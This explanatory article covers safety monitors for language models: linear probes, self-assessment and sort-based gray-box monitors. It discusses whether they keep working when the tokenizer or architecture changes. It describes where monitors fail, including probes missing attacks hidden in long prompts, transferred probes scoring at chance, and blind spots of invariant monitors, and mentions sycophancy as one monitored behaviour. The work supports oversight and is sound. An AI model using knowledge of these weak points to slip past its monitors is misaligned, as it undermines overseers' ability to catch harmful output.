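# Safety monitors that keep working when the language model, its tokenizer or its architecture changes

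## What a safety monitor reads, and what changes when the model changes

A safety monitor is a classifier that runs alongside a language model and estimates the chance of one specified problem, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, a false answer, or a passage memorized from the model's training data. Most monitors are small, and developers usually fit each one to a single model. When a developer replaces that model, the monitor tends to stop working. Some of the reasons are trivial, such as a new numbering of the same words, while others are more fundamental, because the new model has learned different things. Following one prompt through a model makes it easier to distinguish the two kinds.

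### From prompt to answer

A language model works only with numbers, so a program called the tokenizer first converts text into them. It cuts the text into tokens (words, word pieces or single bytes) and looks up each token's number in the vocabulary, the numbered list of all the tokens the model can read and produce. For example, one tokenizer might split the question "Can I mix bleach and vinegar?" into nine tokens: "Can", "I", "mix", "ble", "ach", "and", "vin", "egar" and the question mark.

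The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. In a model with 32 layers and activations 4,096 numbers long, nine tokens produce 288 activations, or about 1.2 million numbers. Each layer also contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head computes a table of weights, in which the row for "egar" might have most of its weight on "ble" and "ach". If the same model has 32 heads per layer, it produces 1,024 of these tables.

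The model converts the final activation at the last position into a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. It might assign 0.80 to "No", 0.07 to "Never", and very little to each of the others. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

A monitor can attach at any of these stages, depending on what its operator can access. With black-box access, it can read only text. The usual black-box monitor is a second language model instructed to judge the conversation, which works well but can be expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) says that a judge about as capable as the original model can add as much as the original model's own cost. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues,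 2026) describes a cheaper variant at Anthropic, in which a short instruction after each response has Claude assess its own conversation. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and raised false alarms on 1% of the others. This monitor doesn't have to be ported to the next model, because that model does the judging itself, though its judgments may differ.

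Gray-box access adds output probabilities, though often only some of them. Fabrizio and Guy note in *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out* that in March 2026 ChatGPT's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Even a partial list gives more information than the chosen token's probability alone. For example, a token chosen with probability 0.4 may have one alternative with probability 0.6, or hundreds of alternatives that share the remaining 0.6, and the model's uncertainty is of a different kind in each case.

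White-box access covers activations and attention tables as well, and for that one needs either the model's weights or the cooperation of whoever runs it. The standard white-box monitor is a linear probe. Its designer chooses one layer, often near the middle, and trains a list of weights *w*, one weight for each number in the activation, plus an offset *b*. With *x* as the activation, averaged over the tokens of the prompt, the score is

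score = *w* · *x* + *b*

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alarm. All this is cheap because the model has computed the activations anyway. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that probes performed about as well as monitors built on medium-sized language models, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

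### Probes in deployed systems

Probes began as a research tool, and large developers now run them on live traffic. Work by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind informed probes that screen prompts to Gemini for cyberattack requests. Their selected probe scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score. On a measure that penalizes false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, its error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. A cascade in which the probe settled the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to a language model did better than either part alone, though the error bars are wide.

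Anthropic uses a similar arrangement. According to its *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, for about 1% more computation. The paper on this system, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. The security vendor NeuralTrust reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came with activation classifiers that can pause an answer midway while a separate check determines whether to block it.

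Probes are still not robust in general. In the Gemini experiments, a plain linear probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of attacks embedded in very long ones, even though the model had not changed. Experiments on moving probes between models have mostly used open models of about 1 to 20 billion parameters, so applying their results to Gemini or Claude is an extrapolation.

### Two ways of scoring a monitor

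The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one. Suppose a monitor gives two harmful prompts the scores 9 and 6, and three harmless prompts the scores 7, 2 and 1. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect monitor would get 100%.

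The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and it depends on the threshold. With the threshold at 5, the monitor flags one of the three harmless prompts. If every score is 5 points higher on a new model, the order of the scores and the AUROC stay the same, but all three harmless prompts are now over the threshold.

A monitor can therefore seem to work well after a model change and still be unusable at its old setting. Bakker and Louizos (2026) report a related result in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. The number of problems their transferred probes caught at a 10% false-positive rate fell by more than the AUROC suggested. For a deployed monitor, the number caught at a fixed false-positive rate probably matters more than AUROC, since nearly all traffic is harmless and even a low rate of false alarms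 annoys many people.

### What differs between two models

The table lists the differences a monitor may run into. The model sizes are from *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026), which moved probes among six recent open models. The token examples are invented.

| What differs | Example | Pure relabeling? |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbering | "mix" is item 412 in one vocabulary and item 5,083 in another | Yes |
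| Vocabulary size | 32,000 items against 128,000 | No: many items in the longer list have no partner |
| Segmentation (where the tokenizer cuts) | "vin" + "egar" against "vinegar" | No: the text is the same, but the positions no longer line up |
| Activation width | 2,560 numbers in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, 3,840 in Google's Gemma-4-12B | No |
| Number of layers | 36 in Qwen3-4B, 42 in Gemma-4-E4B, at the same width | No |
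| Coordinate system of the activations | Harmful prompts raise the 7th number in one model and lower a mixture of 300 numbers in another | Partly |
| Order of attention heads | Head 3 in one copy of a model is head 11 in another copy | Yes |

A difference is pure relabeling if someone could introduce it into a single model without changing what the model does. For example, shuffling the vocabulary list and rearranging the matching weights leaves the model's text unchanged. So does swapping two attention heads within a layer, along with their weights. In most current designs, so does rotating all the activations by a fixed angle, provided the weights on either side undo the rotation.

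A monitor may be invariant or equivariant to such changes. A function is invariant to a change if its output stays the same. The largest probability in a next-token distribution is invariant to renumbering, because it is 0.80 wherever "No" appears in the list. A function is equivariant if its output changes correspondingly. A function that assigns a suspicion score to each vocabulary item is equivariant to renumbering if each item keeps its score when its position changes, so the scores are reordered in the same way as the items.

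An invariant monitor always gives the same score to a model and a relabeled copy of it. But separately trained models differ in what they have learned as well as in their arbitrary numbering, and invariance only guarantees that the numbering won't affect the score. For example, the new model may have no head that does the job of head 3 in the old one. In Alpman and Altun's set, Qwen3.5-9B replaces ordinary attention in some of its layers with another mechanism, so those layers have no attention tables of the usual kind to compare.

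How much of the difference between models is just a change of coordinates seems to depend on the property the monitor detects. When the label described the prompt, such as whether a request was unsafe, Alpman and Altun could rotate one model's probe into another model's coordinates and keep 94% to 99.5% of the amount by which its AUROC exceeded 50%, the score for guessing. They also tested probes for sycophancy, where the label records whether a model changes its answer to suit the user's stated opinion. On one shared set of prompts, the models' labels agreed only weakly, at 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Even a perfect translation of coordinates could not have corrected for this difference in the models' behavior, which explained almost all of the loss from transferring their simplest kind of probe.

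Learned differences also change how often a problem occurs. Bakker and Louizos gave three newer models a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and only 1.0% to 4.8% of the answers were unsafe. Having so few unsafe answers makes it hard to tell whether a transferred monitor works.

### Why a linear probe does not carry over

The most obvious obstacle is that activations from different models can have different lengths. A probe for Qwen3-4B has 2,560 weights and an activation from Gemma-4-12B has 3,840 numbers, so the sum in the formula above is not defined. Cutting off the extra numbers or padding the probe with zeros would produce a meaningless score.

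A probe trained on one model usually does not work on another, even when their activations have the same length. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and a probe with weights (1, 0) reads the first and ignores the second. It gives the activation (3, 1) a score of 3. If a second model is identical except for a quarter turn of its coordinates, the same prompt produces (−1, 3), and the old probe scores it −1. No information has been lost, since a probe with weights (0, 1) would recover the score of 3, but nothing in the old probe indicates that its weights need turning. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and no simple rotation accounts for all of the difference between models. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on activations, therefore fits a map between two models even when they are a smaller and a larger model from the same family. Bakker and Louizos moved probes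 directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth, and the probes scored no better than chance.

Developers must also choose which layer the monitor reads. Layer 20 is more than halfway up a model with 36 layers but less than halfway up one with 42, and the most useful depth can vary with the task.

A monitor is easier to keep working when the successor is trained from the same base model, because the successor normally inherits that model's tokenizer, dimensions and much of its coordinate system. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found that probes for harmful requests kept nearly all their accuracy on such successors.

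### What reuse would save

Without reuse, each new model requires developers to collect labeled examples, run them through the model, choose a layer, and then fit and validate a probe. Fitting the probe takes little of this effort. For the Gemini probes, cybersecurity experts curated and labeled prompts, and the team had to set thresholds against several kinds of traffic.

Whether the old labels still apply depends on what they describe. "This prompt asks for malware" is true whichever model receives the prompt, and Alpman and Altun concede that anyone who still has the labeled texts should usually retrain. They see transfer as a stopgap for cases where the texts are gone, confidential or held by another company. It seems to save a modest amount of labeling: on their four tasks, a transferred probe was equivalent to between about 4 and 57 labeled examples from the new model. Labels such as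 "this answer is wrong" describe one particular model's answers, so somebody has to produce new ones for every release.

Zero-shot transfer, the most demanding form of reuse, means applying a trained monitor to a new model without retraining any part of the monitor or using any labeled examples from the new model. It still allows running unlabeled text through the new model, which several methods depend on.

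### Ignore, translate or learn

Designers have three general ways of dealing with a difference between models. One is to build the monitor to ignore it. LOS-Net, a gray-box monitor that Fabrizio and Guy describe, sorts each next-token distribution from the highest probability to the lowest and keeps only the top of the list, so neither the numbering nor the size of the vocabulary matters. But the sorted list no longer shows which token had which probability. That loss matters for a question about bleach, because a model that gives "No" 0.80 and "Yes" 0.07 looks the same as one with the two reversed.

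Translation keeps that information. If both vocabularies contain "vinegar", a lookup table can pair the two entries, and the monitor still receives the word and its probability. Every token needs a partner in the other vocabulary, or a rule for handling it when there is none, as when one tokenizer splits "vinegar" into "vin" and "egar" and the other keeps it whole.

No lookup table exists for activations, because nobody knows in advance what the 7th number stands for. A designer can instead learn a map from examples run through the models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) gives each model a small adapter into a shared space and trains one set of probes there. These probes reached an average AUROC of 96.6% on the four models that supplied the training data, compared with 96.3% for probes fitted to each model separately. They then ran unchanged on a fifth model, OLMo. But a learned map depends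 on the quality of its examples, and a close fit to them doesn't guarantee that probes will transfer well. Alpman and Altun found that more flexible maps matched ordinary sentences across models more closely than a plain rotation did, but transferred the probes less well.

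## What equivariant learning theory says about invariance and transfer

Ignoring a difference is the most mathematically developed of these three approaches. Most of the work comes from physics and image recognition, where symmetries can be exact. For example, a molecule has the same energy whichever way it faces. The theorems establish exactly what an invariant monitor cannot detect and, under some assumptions, how much invariance reduces the training data needed. They mostly leave open whether a monitor fitted to one model will work on another.

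### Groups, orbits and invariant functions

A group is a collection of transformations that includes doing nothing, the reverse of each member, and the result of doing any two members in a row. The renumberings of a vocabulary form a group, and so do the rotations of an activation and the reorderings of a layer's attention heads. A vocabulary of three tokens has six renumberings, because the first token can take any of three numbers, the second either of the remaining two, and the third the last one. In general, a vocabulary of *V* tokens has *V*! = *V* × (*V* − 1) × … × 1 renumberings.

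The orbit of an input is the set of inputs that the group can turn it into. For example, the next-token distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has an orbit of six lists. The orbit of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has only three, since swapping the two equal entries changes nothing. Different orbits never overlap, so the orbits divide up the whole input space. The set of all orbits is the quotient space.

If *gx* is the result of applying a transformation *g* to an input *x*, an invariant function satisfies *f*(*gx*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x* and every *g* in the group, and an equivariant one satisfies *f*(*gx*) = *g f*(*x*). An invariant function takes a single value on each orbit, so it can be treated as a function of the orbit. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) base their proofs in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* on this fact, replacing each invariant function with an equivalent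 one on the quotient space. An invariant monitor's score therefore cannot depend on anything that varies within an orbit, however large the monitor is and however much data its designers have.

What do such functions look like when the group consists of all reorderings of a list? Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved that they all have the form

*f*(*X*) = ρ( Σ φ(*x*) )

Here φ transforms each element of the collection *X* in the same way, Σ adds up the results, and ρ turns the total into the output. Entropy, a standard measure of a model's uncertainty, has this form, with φ(*p*) = −*p* log *p* and ρ leaving the total unchanged. Any function of this form ignores the order of the elements, because a sum does. Zaheer and colleagues proved the converse, that every function that ignores order has this form, for collections of any size when the elements come from a countable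 set, such as the words of a language. For real numbers, such as probabilities, they could prove it only for collections of a fixed size. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), a survey, states the fixed-size result in terms of approximation, with functions of this form coming arbitrarily close to any continuous invariant function.

Equivariance is even more restrictive. An ordinary neural-network layer that takes in and puts out one number per vocabulary token has *V*² weights, or 10 billion for a vocabulary of 100,000. Zaheer and colleagues showed that such a layer is equivariant to reordering only if its weight matrix has a single value along the diagonal and a single value everywhere else, which leaves two weights to learn.

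Sorting is a simpler way to get invariance. Two lists of probabilities give the same sorted list exactly when one is a rearrangement of the other, so the sorted list identifies the orbit. The sorted list also belongs to the orbit, so *f*(*x*) = *f*(sorted *x*) for every invariant *f*. A monitor that reads the whole sorted list can therefore compute anything an invariant monitor could, such as the entropy or the gap between the two largest probabilities. Sorting removes only the original order, which linked each probability to a token. This holds for one complete list. LOS-Net loses more information because it keeps only the top of the list, and a monitor that sorts each position of an answer separately also loses more.

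### What the right symmetry saves

Invariance should save training data, since the monitor doesn't have to learn from examples that numbering is irrelevant. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, put this on a firm footing. Take any predictor *f* and average its output over all transformations of the input. The average, *f̄*, is invariant. The remainder, *f*⊥ = *f* − *f̄*, averages to zero over each orbit. Then

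error of *f* − error of *f̄* = ‖*f*⊥‖²

where the errors are expected squared errors on new data and ‖*f*⊥‖² is the average squared size of the remainder. The correct answer is invariant, so the remainder can't be tracking any part of it and only adds error. Averaging therefore helps every predictor that isn't already invariant. The result requires that the correct answer really is invariant, that *x* and *gx* are equally likely as inputs, and that any noise in the labels is independent of the input and averages to zero.

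For linear regression, Elesedy and Zaidi calculated the size of the gain. With *n* training examples, *d* normally distributed inputs and *n* > *d* + 1, it is on average

σ² × dim *A* / (*n* − *d* − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the label noise and dim *A* is the number of independent directions in the weights that averaging removes. For reorderings, averaging replaces every weight with the mean of all the weights, so dim *A* = *d* − 1. With 20 inputs and 121 examples the gain is 0.19σ². With 1,021 examples it is 0.019σ², because by then the unconstrained model has nearly learned the symmetry for itself.

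A linear monitor of this kind would be useless on next-token distributions. If all its weights are equal, it can only multiply the sum of the probabilities by a constant, and that sum is always 1. Useful invariant monitors have to be nonlinear, and for those Tahmasebi and Jegelka's result is more relevant. They studied kernel ridge regression, which predicts a value for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. Its error, beyond what noise makes unavoidable, shrinks in proportion to

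(σ² × vol(*M*/*G*) / *n*)^(*s*/(*s* + *d*/2))

where *M* is the input space, *G* the group, vol(*M*/*G*) the volume of the quotient space, *d* now the dimension of that space, and *s* the smoothness of the correct answer, measured roughly by how many times one can differentiate it. If the group is finite, the quotient space has the volume of the input space divided by the number of transformations in the group, |*G*|. The effect is the same as having *n* × |*G*| examples. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also proved that in the worst case no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor.

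For lists of five items, each example counts as 5! = 120 examples. If *s* equals *d*, the exponent is 2/3 and the error falls by a factor of about 24. Infinite groups such as rotations can also lower the dimension *d*, which improves the exponent.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000! renumberings, a number with 456,574 digits. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021), which analyzed similar kernel methods, found that the gain depends on the sample size and reaches the size of the group only in the limit of unlimited data. No realistic data set would come close with a group this large, so one labeled example would be worth far fewer than 100,000! examples. The theorem also requires *s* to be more than half of *d* for the functions that the method fits, so with 100,000 probabilities as inputs, they would need about 50,000 orders of derivatives.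 The correct answer can be rougher, but then the error shrinks more slowly. The gain also depends heavily on the type of function, since the same group removes only 99,999 directions in the linear case.

The comparison behind the number also fits monitors poorly. It assumes a rival learner that sees inputs under every possible numbering and must learn that they are equivalent. A developer fitting a monitor to one model never has this problem, because "mix" is always item 412. Elesedy and Zaidi's assumption that *x* and *gx* are equally likely fails for the same reason. Ignoring the numbering may therefore save few labels on the source model. The main benefit is that the monitor can read a model with a different numbering at all.

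### What the wrong symmetry costs

All these gains require that the correct answer not depend on what the monitor ignores. In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens when it does. They use printed digits to distinguish three cases. A 0 turned upside down is still a 0, so ignoring half-turns is correct for it. A 6 becomes a 9, so ignoring half-turns is incorrect for it. A 4 becomes a shape that isn't in the data, a case they call extrinsic.

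Incorrect symmetry puts a floor under the error. An invariant classifier has to give every input on an orbit the same label, and the best it can do is choose the most common one. It then gets all the other cases on that orbit wrong. In symbols,

error ≥ Σ *k*(orbit)

where *k*(orbit) is the probability of drawing an input that lies on that orbit and doesn't have its most common label. The bound is tight, since a flexible enough invariant classifier reaches it.

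Suppose a model's vocabulary has two tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure", and a monitor reads the distribution for the first token of each answer. The model gets 100 requests for malware. It refuses 30, with the distribution (Sorry 0.9, Sure 0.1), and complies with 70, with (Sorry 0.1, Sure 0.9). Swapping the two tokens turns one distribution into the other, so they share an orbit, and both sort to (0.9, 0.1). A monitor that is invariant to token numbering therefore gives all 100 cases the same score. Its lowest possible error rate is 30%, which it reaches by flagging every answer and raising 30 false alarms. Flagging none misses 70 harmful answers, and flagging at random gives an error rate in between. By contrast, a monitor that can identify the "Sure" token makes no errors.

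If such cases make up 20% of all traffic and no other orbit has mixed labels, the floor across all traffic drops to 6%.

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on printed digits, using a network that ignores quarter-turns and reflections. In theory, it should get at most half of the 6s and 9s right, and at most 90% of all digits. It got 63% of the 6s, 76% of the 9s and 92.5% overall, while an ordinary network got about 95%, 96% and 97%. They suspect it exceeded these limits because in some fonts an upside-down 9 isn't quite a 6.

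Real next-token distributions have a similar loophole, because with 100,000 probabilities, a refusal and a harmful answer will almost never be exact rearrangements of each other. One might sort to (0.90, 0.10, …) and the other to (0.91, 0.09, …). The floor is then technically close to zero, but the monitor has to tell the two apart by small differences that may be unrelated to harm and may not recur in the next model.

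An experiment with a simulated robot suggests that this can hurt performance. The robot had to push one object to the left and another to the right, and its network treated mirror-image scenes as equivalent. Wang and colleagues colored the two sides of the workspace different shades of gray, so the mirror image of a scene could never occur and the error floor was zero. The network still succeeded only 71.5% of the time, while an ordinary network succeeded 99.5% of the time.

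How much symmetry should a designer impose when the right amount is uncertain? Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, split a model's error into two parts. The generalization error comes from having limited data, and more symmetry reduces it. The approximation error comes from functions that the model can no longer represent, and it can grow with more symmetry. Let λ be the share of the group's transformations that the model ignores. With exact symmetry and enough data, their upper bound on the total error is, up to a constant factor,

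a term that doesn't depend on λ + *C*² λ^(2/*D*) + *C*₁ / √(*n*λ)

where *D* is the dimension of the group, and *C* is larger when the correct answer can change more quickly from one input to another. The second term rises with λ and the third falls, so one value of λ minimizes the bound. For a one-dimensional group it shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/5), which means that 32 times as much data halves it. This fits the intuition that extra data makes a doubtful symmetry less worth imposing. But it is a worst-case bound, and Petrache and Trivedi don't expect its minimum to be accurate. Their theory also leaves out the full group of reorderings, which is the group that matters for vocabularies.

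For vocabularies, the share of transformations a monitor ignores may be a poor guide anyway, because the error floor depends on whether the monitor ignores the few swaps that change the label. Suppose a monitor tracks "Sorry" and "Sure" and ignores how the other 99,998 tokens are numbered. It then ignores only about one in ten billion of the possible renumberings. By that measure it has lost almost all of its symmetry, even though it still ignores the numbering of nearly every token. In the example above, the error floor drops from 30% to zero.

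### From relabeled copies to different models

Invariance guarantees the same score for relabeled copies of one model, but not for two separately trained models. If one model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6 on the same prompt, no renumbering of the tokens turns the first distribution into the second. The two distributions lie on different orbits, so an invariant monitor can score them differently. The results above don't cover this case either, because they assume that training and test inputs come from the same distribution.

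Domain adaptation, the study of classifiers that people train on one kind of data and use on another, deals with this problem directly. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that much later work builds on. With high probability,

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + sampling term + best joint error

For a monitor, the source and target are what it reads from the source model and the target model, together with the correct labels. The divergence measures how different the two sets of inputs are, using pairs of classifiers of the monitor's type. It is twice the largest gap, over all such pairs, between how often the two classifiers disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. Estimating the divergence requires no labels, and the sampling term covers the error in that estimate. The best joint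 error is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier of this type can achieve.

To prove the bound, let *h* be the monitor and *h*\* the classifier with the lowest joint error. On the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

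In zero-shot transfer, a developer can measure the source error and estimate the divergence, but can't measure the best joint error without labels from the target model. This matters because invariance can shrink the divergence while raising the best joint error. Suppose the source model complies with 70 of the 100 malware requests, as before, and the target model complies with 30. With a table that identifies the tokens, the rule "flag if Sure is above 0.5" is perfect on both models, so the best joint error is zero. After sorting, every case on either model becomes (0.9, 0.1). The divergence is then zero, but the best joint error is 100%, because flagging everything gives an error of 30% on the source and 70% on the target, and flagging nothing gives the reverse. A developer who picked the better option on the source model would be wrong on 70% of the target's cases and couldn't detect this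 from unlabeled data.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example where alignment fails even though the two domains have equal shares of positive cases. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" makes no mistakes in either domain. Shifting the source inputs up by 1 and the target inputs down by 1 aligns them, so that both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the positive cases are now in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. Any classifier that uses the shifted inputs is therefore wrong about each point in one of the two domains, and its two error rates add up to 100%.

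They also proved that perfect alignment is bound to cause errors when the share of positive cases differs. The intuition is simple: if the inputs look the same in both domains, the monitor flags the same share of both. If 50% of the source cases are harmful and 2% of the target cases are, then the two error rates must add up to at least 48%. Their theorem also covers imperfect alignment:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (label distance − input distance)²

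The distances are Jensen–Shannon distances, which range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The theorem applies when the label distance is the larger one. The theorem is looser than the direct count and guarantees only about 13% in this example. A gap of this size is realistic, given how few unsafe answers Bakker and Louizos got from newer models.

This threatens some monitors more than others. Sorting doesn't force two models to look alike, so if one refuses more often, the difference may still appear in its sorted lists. The danger is greater for methods that keep adjusting a learned map until the source and target are indistinguishable. Zhao and colleagues trained one such method to transfer digit recognition from one image collection to another. Accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, even as accuracy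 on the source kept improving. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such algorithms "fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ".

If both models get the same prompts and the label describes the prompt, the share of positive cases is the same for both. A safer successor will change that share if the label instead describes the model's behavior, such as unsafe answers or sycophancy.

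These bounds apply to the share of decisions a monitor gets wrong, which is a weak measure when harms are rare. If 2% of cases are harmful, a monitor that never flags anything has an error rate of only 2%. A low bound on target error therefore doesn't show that a monitor is useful, and none of these results directly bounds its AUROC or the number of problems it catches at a fixed false-positive rate.

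### Built-in symmetry when data and compute are plentiful

A designer can also train the monitor to learn the symmetry instead of building it into the monitor's structure. One way is data augmentation, which adds randomly transformed copies of the training examples. The best evidence comparing the two approaches comes from physics, and it mostly favors building the symmetry in. Many researchers still expect learning it to work better in the long run, because large models can learn symmetries from data and the specialized layers that build them in are often slow. High-profile models of protein folding have taken the learning approach.

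Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained a standard transformer and one equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in space to predict how solid objects move and collide. With limited data the equivariant model performed better, but data augmentation closed the gap if training made enough passes over the data. With plentiful data and equal compute, the equivariant model performed better at every budget from 10^16 to 10^19 operations, by a similar factor each time. These budgets are theoretical operation counts, and actual training times for the same count could differ by as much as a factor of ten, partly because the equivariant model used the hardware less efficiently.

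In a larger test, the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four types of network on up to 34 million molecules to predict energies and forces. Error fell as a power of compute for all four, but it fell faster for networks with more elaborate built-in symmetry, whether compute was measured in operations or hours of training. Teaching the symmetry to an unconstrained network by penalizing its errors on randomly rotated molecules did not seem to give the same benefit. Averaging the unconstrained network's predictions over several rotations lowered its error by a constant factor but didn't make it improve faster with scale.

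It isn't clear how much of this applies to monitors. The laws of physics have exact rotational symmetry, whereas the coordinates of two language models match only approximately. Both of Brehmer and colleagues' transformers were already equivariant to the order of their inputs, so their comparison doesn't measure the value of ignoring order. Monitors are also far smaller than these networks and usually train on far fewer examples, and theory predicts that a correct symmetry helps most under those conditions.

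Sorting 100,000 probabilities takes very little compute next to running the language model, so the usual objection to built-in symmetry, that it takes too much compute, hardly applies to vocabulary numbering. Sorting is also exact, while augmentation could only sample a tiny fraction of the possible renumberings. The drawback is that sorting discards information. With activations, designers have less choice, since they have to estimate the transformation from examples or find features that are roughly the same in both models. Petrache and Trivedi's theory allows for this kind of approximate symmetry. Letting a model deviate from exact symmetry by up to ε adds 2ε to the bound on generalization error and reduces the bound on approximation error. The constants in the bound are too loose to determine how much deviation to allow, so developers have to find out by testing on other models.

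## Sorting next-token probabilities to ignore vocabulary order

The numbering of the vocabulary is the easiest difference between two models to ignore, because it has no effect on what a model does. A transformer uses a token's number in only two places. At the input, the number determines which row of the embedding matrix, which holds one vector per token, the model reads. At the output, the number identifies the token's column in the output matrix. The model multiplies its final activation by this matrix to get logits, or raw scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The layers in between work only with vectors.

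Anyone who reorders the rows and the columns in the same way therefore gets a model that behaves identically. Let *E* be the embedding matrix, *U* the output matrix, and *P* the matrix that carries out a renumbering π. The renumbered model has

*E*′ = *PE* and *U*′ = *UP*ᵀ

If the final activation is *h*, the logits change from *hU* to *hUP*ᵀ, which are the same numbers in a new order. Softmax treats every entry alike, so the probabilities change order in the same way. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, states the result as a lemma:

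*p*(next token | context) = *p*′(π(next token) | π(context))

For example, "mix" might move from item 412 to item 5,083. If its row, its column and its entry in the tokenizer's list all move together, every prompt gets the same answers with the same probabilities. Because this symmetry is exact, a monitor loses nothing by ignoring the numbering. But sorting discards much more than the numbering, and a monitor may need some of that information.

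### How LOS-Net works

*Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2026) presents LOS-Net, the main monitor built on sorting. LOS-Net is designed to detect contamination, meaning that a model saw a given passage during training, and hallucination, which in the paper's experiments means a wrong answer.

LOS-Net takes two inputs. The first is a matrix *X* with a row for each of the *N* positions in a text and a column for each of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary, so each row is one next-token distribution. The second is a list *p* of the probabilities the language model assigned to the tokens actually in the text. The text is the suspected passage when detecting contamination and the model's own answer when detecting hallucination.

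For a 500-token answer from a model with a vocabulary of 100,000, the matrix contains 50 million probabilities. LOS-Net sorts each row from highest to lowest and keeps the first *K* entries, normally 1,000, which reduces the matrix to 500,000 numbers. Every model's rows then have the same length, and the order of the entries no longer depends on how the model numbers its vocabulary.

Sorting also hides which entry in each row belongs to the token in the text, so LOS-Net adds that information back. It takes the token's probability *p*ᵢ and its rank *r*ᵢ, the number of vocabulary items that had a higher probability. The rank matters because a probability of 0.1 can mean quite different things. If the top token has 0.12, the model was unsure and the text contains one of its favorites. If the top token has 0.85, the text contains something the model did not expect. An earlier version of the paper,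 *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (2025), gives the formula for combining the two numbers:

encodingᵢ = *p*ᵢ × scaled *r*ᵢ × *w*₁ + *p*ᵢ × *w*₂

The scaled rank runs from −1 to 1, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are lists of weights that LOS-Net learns. For some of the contamination data, LOS-Net instead looks up a learned vector for each rank.

At each position, LOS-Net compresses the *K* sorted probabilities with a learned matrix and attaches the rank encoding. It then passes the sequence of *N* vectors through a small transformer, which can compare positions with one another. An extra position collects information from the others, and a final linear layer turns that information into a score. The network has one or two layers and about a million parameters. It adds about a hundred-thousandth of a second per text to the language model's running time.

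### Earlier scores as special cases

Before LOS-Net, most gray-box monitors were fixed formulas. A well-known one for detecting contamination is Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of the least likely *K*% of tokens in a text. This *K* is unrelated to the length of the sorted rows. The method is based on the idea that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens the model finds very unlikely, while a memorized text contains fewer. Suppose a passage has ten tokens and *K* is 20. If the two least likely tokens have probabilities 0.01 and 0.04, the score is the average of −4.61 and −3.22, or about −3.9. If they have probabilities 0.2 and 0.3, the score is about −1.4, which suggests memorization.

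Bar-Shalom and colleagues describe Min-K% and several other formulas as gated scoring functions. Such a function gives each position a confidence κᵢ and a weight *g*ᵢ, sets a threshold *T*, and adds up the weights of the positions that reach the threshold:

*R* = Σ *g*ᵢ over all positions with κᵢ ≥ *T*

Min-K% has κᵢ = −*p*ᵢ. Its threshold is minus the *K*th percentile of the probabilities, so only the least likely tokens pass, and *g*ᵢ is log *p*ᵢ divided by the number of tokens that pass. The average log-probability of the whole text is the case where every token passes. A refinement called Min-K%++ replaces log *p*ᵢ with

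(log *p*ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

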